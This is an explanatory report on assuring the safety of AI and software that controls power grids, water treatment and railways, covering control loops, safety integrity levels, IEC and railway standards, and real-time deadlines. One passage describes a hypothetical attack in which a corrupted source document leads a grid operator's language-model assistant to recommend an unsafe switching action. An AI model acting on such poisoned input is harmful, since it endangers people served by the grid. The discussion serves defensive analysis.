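# Safety assurance for AI and software in critical infrastructure: cyberattacks, real-time deadlines and insurance

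## How critical infrastructure is controlled and where AI enters

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as power grids, water plants and railways. Computers control most of it automatically. They measure a physical quantity, such as pressure, voltage or speed, and then move a valve, open a switch or apply a brake to keep that quantity where it should be. Engineers call these computers and devices operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The main difference, according to the US standards institute NIST in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), is that logic running in OT directly affects the physical world, so a bug can, for example, put too much chlorine in a town's water.

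For decades, OT software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some operators are now adding learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Whether such a component is safe enough depends first on where it sits in the control system and what equipment it can control.

### One loop, from sensor to pump

In a drinking water system, for example, a pump adds chlorine and a sensor downstream measures how much the water contains. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates how fast the pump should run. The pump is the actuator, the part that changes the physical process. When its speed changes, so does the amount of chlorine entering the water. The sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

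The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets pumps, valves or switches. Its arithmetic can be simple. If the target chlorine dose is 2 milligrams per litre (2 grams per cubic metre) and 500 cubic metres of water pass the pump each hour, the pump must deliver 2 × 500 = 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour.

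A controller that does only this sum runs in "open loop", meaning it follows an established setting and never checks the result. If the chemical in the tank has weakened, the dose will be too low and the controller won't detect the error. A closed loop adds a correction proportional to the gap between the measured and target chlorine. It usually also adds one term for how long the gap has lasted and another for how fast it is changing. The remaining option is manual mode, in which people do everything.

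Control loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the set point for another. NIST gives cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes. In a water plant, a slow outer loop might calculate the right dose every few minutes while a fast inner loop keeps the pump at that dose. A learned component can therefore replace the outer loop without changing the inner one.

Operators monitor and adjust all this equipment through screens called human-machine interfaces. When the equipment is spread across a city or country, the screens are part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which lets operators monitor and command many remote controllers. A central server polls the field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends back new set points. A refinery or treatment works on a single site more often uses a distributed control system, which does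 much the same job within that site.

The remote controllers run their local processes themselves, so a broken link to the control centre may not stop anything immediately, but it prevents operators from monitoring those processes. NIST describes a scenario in which a microwave network fails and a transmission operator loses monitoring and control. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a spreading blackout that affects water treatment and pipelines.

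Where a process is dangerous, engineers add a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. An SIS has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Traditionally it had no connection to the ordinary controls, so a fault in them could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two exchange data, which gives operators more information but reduces the separation. A plant too small for a full SIS can apply the same principle with, for example, an independent cut-out that stops a dosing pump at a fixed chlorine level.

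### A relay, a dosing pump and a train's brakes

How much an error matters, and how soon, varies enormously from one loop to the next.

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. When a tree falls across the line and the current surges, the relay signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, normally within a fraction of a second. If the relay acts late, the current can burn conductors and wreck transformers, and relays farther away may trip in its place and cut off far more customers. If it trips when there is no fault, it disconnects a healthy line and shifts that line's power to neighbouring lines, which may overload if the grid is heavily loaded. A control centre that polls every few seconds is too slow to direct a relay, so such devices usually carry local programming and act without waiting for instructions.

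The dosing pump can respond more slowly because water takes minutes or hours to pass through a plant's tanks. A late correction may do little harm if somebody catches the error before the water leaves the plant. But a wrong dose is easy to miss. Too little disinfectant lets microbes survive, and too much of a corrosive chemical can injure people who drink the water. Plants also dose coagulant, which makes fine dirt clump together and settle. If the dose is too low, cloudy water reaches the filters, and the particles can shield microbes from the disinfectant.

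A braking supervision system compares a train's speed with the distance left to the point where it must stop, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. The train needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, that is 1,000 metres, and every second of delay adds 40 metres. If the brake command comes late, the train can run into track that another train occupies. An unnecessary command delays passengers and may cause some to fall, but it usually leaves the train safely at a standstill. The relay and the pump have no safe state as obvious as this. Tripping a line can destabilise a grid, and stopping the pump sends out untreated water unless something also stops the flow.

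### Safety and security

Safety means that the system does no harm. Control engineers are most concerned with functional safety, the part that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. Security means that others cannot misuse the system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, strictly distinguishes the two terms and defines security by the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

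A relay with a mistyped setting is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. An intruder who copies the relay's settings without changing them has breached its security but not yet hurt anyone. If the intruder alters the settings, both safety and security have failed.

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks call for different evidence. Safety engineers estimate how often parts fail by chance, and two independent devices seldom fail by chance in the same minute. An attacker can disable both on purpose, so NIST warns that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, describes a coordinated attack on renewable-energy systems in Poland in December 2025.

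Safety and security can also conflict. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but it could keep an operator from giving the stop command in an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

### Where AI sits on the Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0, the physical process, to 5, the corporate office. The model also guides network design. For example, a typical firewall policy blocks a business computer at level 4 from connecting directly to anything at level 2 or below. The table places AI uses where CISA does, and includes both established and potential uses.

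| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, breakers, brakes | Supply the data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
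| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows, analysis of exported OT data, threat detection |

*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) shows how small a model near the equipment can be. Its example is a tiny model built for a remotely operated machine that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. The machine fluidises the seabed with water jets, and a guide then pushes the cable down. If the force on the cable passes a safety limit, the guide retracts. The cable may then end up too shallow, and the crew may have to make a costly second pass.

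The model fits in 32 kilobytes on a microcontroller and predicts harmful load peaks up to three minutes ahead. It can do this because the forward jets work about 15 metres ahead of the guide, which reaches the same soil about 3.6 minutes later at a typical speed of 250 metres an hour.

The model scored 0.84 on a standard measure, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous moment above a randomly chosen harmless one 84% of the time. That is useful to an operator deciding whether to slow down, but far below what a relay would need. Adding the engineers' own knowledge of the process halved the false alarms. Scaramuzza and Tamburri also estimate an 11% cut in unproductive time, based on replaying recorded data, which cannot show how crews would respond to live warnings.

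Language models are mostly used on business networks, at the top of the table, often with data that operators have exported from OT. They are poorly suited to being controllers because they can produce plausible falsehoods, and because their designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers.

### Advising, changing set points, acting

Two models at the same level can differ greatly in how much they control. Suppose a learned component calculates that the chlorine dose should rise to 2.4 milligrams per litre. It might show that figure to an operator, who decides whether to enter it. It might write the figure into the PLC as a new set point, in which case the PLC, programmed to reject anything outside 1 to 4, would still control the pump. Or it might control the pump directly.

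The burden of proof rises with each step, because each removes a check that could have caught a mistake. For a component that only advises, the operator needs to know how often the advice is right and whether staff can tell when it is wrong. For one that changes set points, somebody has to show that every value in the permitted range is tolerable, and every sequence of values too, since a dose could swing between 1 and 4 all night without breaking the limit. A component that drives the equipment directly must also respond on time, every time, and only the separate safety system is left to catch its mistakes. CISA warns that problems under this kind of active control can escalate before operators notice them, and advises operators to limit it unless a person stays in the loop.

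Some equipment, such as a relay that must trip in a fraction of a second, acts too fast for a person to approve each action. AI can advise the engineers who choose the relay's settings weeks beforehand, but during a fault a learned component would either act without human approval or have no role.

An AI assistant that only gives advice can still lead to unsafe actions. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in the research review *SoK*, describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses a language-model assistant for incidents and maintenance planning. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally correct. The human operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. With the human check no longer working, bad advice could affect even the protection settings.

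Their remedy is "bounded deployment", which restricts what the AI may do, what it connects to and how much damage it could cause, and adds human approval and a way to undo its actions. That seems right, but human approval is the step that fails in their story, so much of the protection has to come from the other limits.

### AI in service in 2025 and 2026

The clearest cases of AI in control come from the water sector. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by South Korea's state water company, K-water, reports that the company has fitted AI to 43 treatment plants. The software recalculates valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules from live readings every one to five minutes. To set the coagulant dose, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae, then predicts the dose with a model for that type. The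 plant applies the dose automatically. The models are mostly simple ones, such as decision-tree ensembles, trained on one to three years of each plant's data. Under the older method, an operator ran a laboratory test, consulted a reference table and set the dose by hand, which took more than 30 minutes after a sudden change in the water.

Most of this is set-point control, although choosing valve openings comes close to direct action. Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* lists eight processes under autonomous AI control at K-water's AI plant, including chlorine injection. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited K-water's Hwaseong plant, also describes AI running the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. Another Korean operator, the city of Daejeon, planned full operation of AI-based automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant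 from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

So a learned component already runs something very like the dosing pump above, but how safely it does so is harder to establish. Shin puts the savings at about $6.8 million a year and promises "zero human error", but does not report how many doses were wrong, how often operators overrode the system, or how many of the 43 plants run unattended. The reported cut in chemical use also varies, from Shin's 4% for the first trial at Hwaseong to Aquatech's 19% for the later programme.

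The boldest documented use of AI control in energy is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents now "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal there, a process that uses a chemical called amine to strip corrosive gases out of natural gas. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and checked their reliability before connecting them to the plant's existing control system, to keep that system's safety functions in force. The company introduced the agents in three phases.

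Before the evaluation was finished, a vendor reported that the new controller cut amine and steam use by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. The order of work is more instructive than these savings because it kept the old protections in place beneath the new controller.

Electric utilities have mostly used AI for advice rather than control. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that they use it to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, and that one obstacle to wider use is outputs that nobody can audit. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them afterwards. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes US Department of Energy funding for tools to support grid operators in real time, but these have not yet been deployed. Even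 advisory use worries some overseers. A New York audit of utilities' AI use found a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

This caution may not last. Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, wrote in September 2026 that power grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos sells monitoring for these systems, so Lee has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the Korean and Saudi cases also suggest that AI is moving into the control loop.

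In transport, the most familiar learned component with direct control is the software that steers and brakes Waymo's driverless taxis, which carried paying passengers in several American cities in 2025. That record transfers poorly to trains, because a taxi can pull over within a few car lengths, while a train at speed may need a kilometre of clear track to stop. Rail also has less need for learned software in this role. The rail SCADA system in NIST's guide can stop a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section, which requires only a sensor and a fixed rule.

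## Setting the required level of safety

To set the required level of safety, engineers decide how often an accident would be tolerable and estimate how often it would happen with the protection already in place. A safety function, an automatic action that brings the process to a safe state, must then reduce the estimated frequency to the tolerable level. Engineers can treat a learned component as a possible cause of the accident or as part of the protection against it, but the second is much harder to justify.

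Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the method. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, which have hazards much like those of a chemical dosing pump.

### From hazard to target

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires the team assessing a plant's hazards to describe each hazardous event, what could contribute to it (including human error), its likelihood and its severity. The team must consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It must also record its assumptions so that later engineers can check them against what actually happens.

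For the dosing pump, suppose the hazardous event is a chlorine overdose large enough to injure people who drink the water. It begins when the controller fails and runs the pump too fast. An alarm should then prompt an operator to stop the pump. If the alarm fails or the operator doesn't respond, an independent cut-out should stop the pump.

The usual way to put numbers on such a chain is layer-of-protection analysis, which IEC describes in an annex to Part 3 of the standard. The team multiplies the frequency of the first failure by the chance that each independent layer of protection also fails:

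- The controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year.
- The alarm response fails 1 time in 10, so an overdose would get past the operator 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century.
- The tolerable frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year, or 0.00002.
- The cut-out may therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.00002 / 0.01 = 0.002.

This last figure is the cut-out's required probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. The requirement allows an average of one failure in 500 demands.

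The tolerable frequency is a policy choice that strongly affects the result. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American version of the standard since 1994, notes that some countries set numerical limits on the public's risk of death, while the United States leaves the choice to operating companies. If the water company chose a limit ten times stricter, the cut-out could fail at most once in 5,000 demands.

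The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose the overdose begins because the chlorine sensor clogs and reads too low. The controller adds more chlorine, and an alarm fed by the same sensor stays silent. The team then can't count the alarm as protection, and if this happens 0.1 times a year, the cut-out needs a PFD of 0.0002. A cut-out that relied on the same sensor would also fail. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis for each way the overdose could start and add the frequencies together.

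Besides a numerical target, IEC requires engineers to define each safety function's safe state, how quickly the system must reach it, and how many false trips are acceptable. They must also look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as a stopped chlorine pump and flowing water.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers sort these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. The pump's cut-out has a target of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2.

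| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as the cut-out. The other column covers functions needed more often or continuously, which are likely to be needed before a test finds a hidden fault. Examples are a relay on a line that lightning strikes several times a year and the supervision of a train's speed.

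For a low-demand function, the PFD depends on how often the equipment fails and how long a failure stays hidden. Take a single channel, meaning one chain of sensor, logic and switch, that develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate λ per hour. Staff test it every T hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is close to zero, and just before the next one it is about λT. A demand could come at any time in between, so the average is about half of that:

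PFD ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds when λT is much smaller than 1, every test finds every fault, and repairs are quick.

Suppose the cut-out's sensor fails dangerously 0.003 times a year, its logic 0.001 times and the switch that cuts the pump's power 0.008 times, a total of 0.012 dangerous failures a year. With one test a year, the PFD is 0.012 / 2 = 0.006. This is within SIL 2 but three times the pump's target of 0.002, so a product sold as "SIL 2" could still miss the target. Testing every four months would reduce the PFD to the required 0.002.

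Adding a second channel, with either one able to stop the pump, helps less when some faults affect both. If two such channels failed independently and staff tested them once a year, both would be out of action on about 5 demands in 100,000. But if one fault in ten affects both channels, as when sediment blocks two sensors, these shared faults alone would disable both on about 60 demands in 100,000 (a PFD of about 0.0006), more than ten times as many. These figures also exclude deliberate attacks on several layers at once.

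IEC advises process plants to avoid relying on a single function at SIL 4, the highest level, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Changing the process or adding another layer of protection is usually better. For example, a smaller tank of concentrated chlorine would limit any overdose, whatever the electronics did.

### How reliable an ordinary controller may be

The controller's 0.1 failures a year is close to the lowest rate that IEC 61511 allows the team to assume for a controller not built to the standard. Engineers seldom build everyday controllers to it. The limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 11 years, which most companies round to one in ten.

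Marszal, on the Kenexis podcast, calls this figure "really pessimistic". At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, far more than most plants have. He defends the figure because staff often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, or switch one to manual and forget about it. The figure is also the failure rate at which SIL 1 begins for continuous operation, so a company that claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller, and must design, test and maintain it as one.

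Ordinary controllers can also provide protection, for example by slowing the pump when the chlorine level is high. Kenexis explains that a plant may credit such protection with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most. No more than two items in one accident scenario may run through the ordinary control system, and the two need separate sensors and input cards. If the control system caused the problem, the cause counts as one of them. At the dosing pump, the plant could then credit either an alarm that runs through the control system or a dose limit programmed into it, but not both.

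The same rules apply to learned controllers. A neural network can set the chlorine dose without meeting a SIL if the plant claims no more risk reduction for it than for an ordinary controller and an independent safety function can handle its errors. Yokogawa's AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant work under a similar arrangement.

But a limit on the failure rate a plant may claim does not show that the controller achieves that rate. Long experience suggests that 0.1 failures a year is pessimistic for conventional loops, but learned controllers have no comparable record. Even K-water has not published its number of wrong doses, which is the figure this calculation starts from.

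If a learned controller made a dangerous error once a year instead of once every ten years, overdoses would be ten times as frequent. The cut-out would then need a PFD of 0.0002, which is SIL 3, but the plant might have bought only SIL 2. IEC requires plants to compare how often a safety function is actually needed with how often the team assumed it would be. This check matters more than usual for a learned controller, and it should count every occasion when an operator stepped in before the cut-out was needed. The count should restart after retraining, since the new model may fail at a different rate.

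Duplicating the controller would not help much. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 does not count a standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share parts and software. Kenexis adds that the standby takes over only if the system detects the fault. Two copies of one neural network also share every error from training, and the system may not detect a wrong dose as a fault if the network outputs it with high confidence.

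A company can avoid the 10⁻⁵ limit by rebuilding a conventional controller to SIL 1. This is much harder with a learned controller, because the methods in the standards were not designed for trained software.

### Random faults and built-in errors

When a relay contact welds shut after years of use, that is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict which contact will fail, but records from thousands of similar contacts give a failure rate, and periodic tests find the failed ones. The formula above works well for such faults.

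Software does not wear out, but it can fail because of a programming mistake. If the cut-out's software misreads any chlorine level above 10 milligrams per litre as zero, it will fail every time the level passes 10, in every plant that has installed it. Yearly tests at 5 milligrams per litre will never reveal the problem. Engineers call a failure systematic when it has a definite cause that only a change to the design or to the way people work can remove.

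Under the standards, developers must show that random faults stay below a maximum probability, but for systematic errors they follow prescribed methods (*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, 2024). For conventional software these methods include writing a precise specification, reviewing the code and testing it against each requirement. A higher SIL calls for stricter methods.

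The draft of the next IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved. For software, then, a SIL mostly describes how carefully people built it, not a measured failure rate. That may be reasonable for code, where long experience connects careful development with fewer faults, but careful development is a much weaker basis for assigning a SIL to a trained model.

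A neural network has no line of code for "stop the pump above 4 milligrams per litre". A reviewer can read the millions of numbers set in training and still not know what the network will do. Even if the training program has no errors, the model can still be wrong because its data left out a situation such as a flood. Extra training data may not solve this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, warns that repeated training on common cases can pull a model away from rare but real ones. A model that keeps learning in service also moves away from the version that engineers tested.

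In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings are hard to analyze. But engineers can check most older AI much like other software, because it is built from explicit logical rules.

One alternative is to measure a model's failure rate statistically. An engineer could test the model on many realistic emergencies and count the failures, though supporting a PFD of 0.002 this way takes about 1,500 emergencies in a row without a failure. Ladkin notes that such methods are controversial for safety-related software. The result would hold only while real emergencies resembled the tested ones, and a change in the river upstream could make them differ. Still, a measured rate with this known weakness seems more informative than a SIL based on procedures that do not fit the software.

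### Uses of AI in a safety function

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers address functional safety in systems that use AI. According to ISO and IEC, established functional safety standards at the time did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

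It then sorts applications by usage level, which depends on how the AI could affect a safety function. Levels A and B are each split into grade 1, where the AI can make decisions automatically, and grade 2, where it cannot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the dosing pump |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide what it does | A neural network decides when to stop the pump |
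| A2 | Part of the safety system, without that power | A model checks the cut-out's sensor for drift |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool proposes the trip level or writes test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller sets the dose and sometimes triggers the cut-out |
| D | Outside, and separated well enough to have no effect | A model forecasts pump maintenance from exported data |

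Level C is the easiest to overlook. The learned dosing controller has no safety function, but every mistake it makes may create a demand on the cut-out, and the required SIL depends on such demands being rare.

The report also defines three technology classes. Developers can build and check class I technology with existing safety standards. A decision tree small enough for an engineer to read branch by branch might qualify. For class II, the existing standards are sufficient only when combined with other known methods. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

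Developers fill the gap in class II by dividing the work into three stages: acquiring the data, training the model and producing outputs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) illustrates the procedure. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, such as robustness to unfamiliar inputs, then the methods for checking them and the results that count as a pass. For the dosing pump, they might require training data from at least ten storms, and then a correct response to storms the model has never seen.

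The classes are partly circular. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by a German commission for occupational safety standards while the report was still a draft, points out that a technology's class depends on whether it complies with safety standards, although the report exists because those standards neglect AI. The technology's own features don't affect its class. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. For example, a level A1 function that protects an empty shed would rank above a level C controller at a chlorine store. Operators therefore can't use the levels as a substitute for the hazard analysis.

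Ladkin raises a different objection, to the report's division of an AI system into a learned model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. This division lets engineers check the algorithm with existing methods, but Ladkin argues that it does not fit NASA's experimental F-15 aircraft, in which a neural network helped convert the pilot's inputs into commands for a damaged plane. The network was part of the controller, and its output moved the aircraft. The same problem arises in infrastructure, where a learned controller that drives a pump directly is closer to the F-15 than to a model that answers queries.

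TR 5469 is also only guidance, so nobody can be certified as meeting its requirements. Ladkin adds that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice.

### New editions of the standards

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. The most important change is the requirements part, since a technical report like TR 5469 can only provide information. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. The series keeps TR 5469's three uses of AI and, according to BSI, the British standards body, includes details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety.

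IEC is also revising IEC 61508 itself for the first time since 2010. IEC's (2026) summary of the new edition lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI, using technology classes, although KAN reported in 2022 that the revision would leave AI out. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

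The new edition will not settle how to certify a neural network. In the 2025 IEC draft, Part 1 applies on its own to class I software, but to class II only together with the extra requirements in TS 22440, a document from another committee. Part 1's scope gives no such route for class III, although a draft scope of the software part that BSI presented for comment does mention that class. Operators should check how the published text treats class III before they rely on it.

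A note in the same IEC draft allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class, even class III. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running a neural network that has no SIL itself. This could mislead buyers, because the computer's rating covers the chance that a chip fails, not the chance that the network has learned the wrong dose.

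### Railway standards

The system that supervises a train's braking comes under a separate European family of standards. EN 50126 sets out how to specify and demonstrate reliability and safety over a system's whole life. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EN 50128 covered software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. According to CENELEC (2001), the European body for electrical standards, EN 50126 and EN 50128 were developed from early drafts of IEC 61508, and EN 50129 follows its principles.

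Braking supervision works continuously, so its target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For the most serious hazards, the target is SIL 4. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would run 5 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, the fleet would have an average of one every 200 years. At 10⁻⁵, the limit for an ordinary controller in a process plant, it would have about 50 a year.

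The railway standards allow little use of AI here. EN 50128 rated AI for correcting faults "not recommended" at SILs 1 to 4, so the supplier had to justify any use of it. EN 50716 did not provide an established way to certify a trained network for such a function. A learned component can still help drive the train, for instance by choosing an energy-saving speed, as long as conventional supervision applies the brakes when the train goes too fast.

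## Meeting hard real-time deadlines

A cut-out or brake can activate every time it is needed and still fail to prevent harm because it acts too late. Engineers therefore start from the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. Sensing, communication, computing and actuation (the movement of the breaker, valve or brake) must take less time than that in total.

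### Dividing the process safety time

In a modern substation, separate devices do these jobs. One measures the current and sends the readings over an Ethernet network. The relay analyses them and sends a trip message to a device at the breaker, which opens the breaker. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) calculates the total delay by adding up such steps. Suppose the line's equipment can withstand a fault for 150 milliseconds (ms):

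- Measuring and reporting the current takes 5 ms.
- Recognising the fault takes 20 ms.
- Delivering the trip message takes 3 ms.
- Opening the breaker takes 60 ms.

The total is 88 ms, which leaves 62 ms in reserve. A learned component that double-checks the relay's decision would fit if it always took 30 ms, but not if it occasionally took 80 ms. If a backup controller had to take over from a late one, detecting the delay and switching over would also take time from this reserve.

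Moving parts often take up most of the time available before a deadline. Suppose a train's braking supervision allows 100 metres for reaction before the brakes reach full force. At 40 metres per second, the train covers that distance in 2.5 seconds. If the brakes need 2 seconds to build up force, only half a second remains for measuring the speed, computing and sending the command.

These are hard deadlines, meaning that a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. A forecast of next month's pump maintenance has a soft deadline, because it is nearly as useful an hour late.

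### Deadlines in each sector

Substations have some of the tightest deadlines. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest class of trip message must arrive within 3 ms under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) gives 4 ms for distance protection, a common way of detecting line faults. These messages, known as GOOSE, are fast because they skip the steps most networks use to confirm delivery and resend lost data. Instead, the sender repeats each new message several times at lengthening intervals.

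The voltage and current readings come even faster. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists eight standard formats. The slowest sends a message every 625 microseconds (µs), and the fastest every 10.4 µs.

A PLC copies its inputs once at the start of each cycle, called a scan, and uses that copy throughout the scan. A scan typically takes 1 to 100 ms, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PLC programs. If an input changes just after the PLC copies it, the PLC doesn't read the change until the next scan, so a response can take nearly two scans. Timers are also imprecise. In the timing model of *K-ESBMC* (2026), a timer acts only after a whole number of scans, so a 250 ms timer on a PLC with a 100 ms scan takes 300 ms.

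A watchdog timer aborts the scan if the PLC program overruns a fixed time budget, as *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains. A slow neural network inside the program could therefore disrupt every loop the PLC runs, including loops that don't use the network.

Grid frequency control usually has to respond within seconds. When a power station trips, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls, at first by *f*Δ*P*/2*H* per second, where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the share of generation lost, and *H* is the energy stored in the spinning machines, expressed as seconds of full output. If a small 50-hertz grid with an *H* of 5 seconds loses 5% of its generation, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 / (2 × 5) = 0.25 hertz a second. If the grid starts disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz, reserves have about four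 seconds to act. The much larger continental European grid allows more time. The EU's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation requires the first reserves to deliver half their response within 15 seconds of a large deviation and all of it within 30.

| Task | Time available |
|---|---|
| Handling one message of current and voltage readings | 10.4 to 625 µs |
| Delivering the fastest class of trip message | 3 ms |
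| Completing a PLC scan | 1 to 100 ms |
| Sensing, computing and sending a brake command, in the example above | 0.5 seconds |
| Delivering the first frequency reserves in continental Europe | 15 seconds for half, 30 for all |
| Recalculating doses and other settings at K-water's plants | 1 to 5 minutes |

### How delay destabilises a control loop

Delay can also make a control loop unstable, even if no single late answer does harm. A controller that acts on old readings may keep adding chlorine after the level has recovered. It then cuts the dose too far for the same reason, and each swing can be larger than the last.

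A control loop's delay margin is the extra delay it can tolerate. Engineers calculate it from the loop's crossover frequency and phase margin. The crossover frequency is roughly the fastest variation that the controller can still correct effectively. The phase margin is how much further the corrections could lag at that frequency before they made the variation worse.

delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

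For a loop with a phase margin of 45° (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, the delay margin is 0.785 / 10 = 0.079 seconds, or 79 ms. Performance suffers well before that point. An extra 50 ms of delay would use up 29 of the 45 degrees, and the loop would oscillate for a long time after each disturbance. A PLC with a 100 ms scan could not run this loop.

A slow dosing loop might have the same phase margin and a crossover frequency of 0.001 radians per second. Its delay margin would be 785 seconds, about 13 minutes, so a model that took 30 seconds to recommend a dose would barely affect stability.

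The formula assumes a constant delay. If a model takes 5 ms on one cycle and 60 ms on the next, engineers need to either use a more complicated analysis or hold every output until a fixed point in the cycle, which makes every delay as long as the longest one.

### Why average speed proves nothing

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image-recognition network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI close to equipment. The network had to produce a result every 100 ms. It took 14.5 ms on average when run on the computer's otherwise idle main processor (CPU). When other work loaded the CPU to 25%, the average rose to 33 ms, a third of the limit, but the slowest 1% of results took more than 111 ms. At ten results a second, the network would miss a deadline about every ten seconds.

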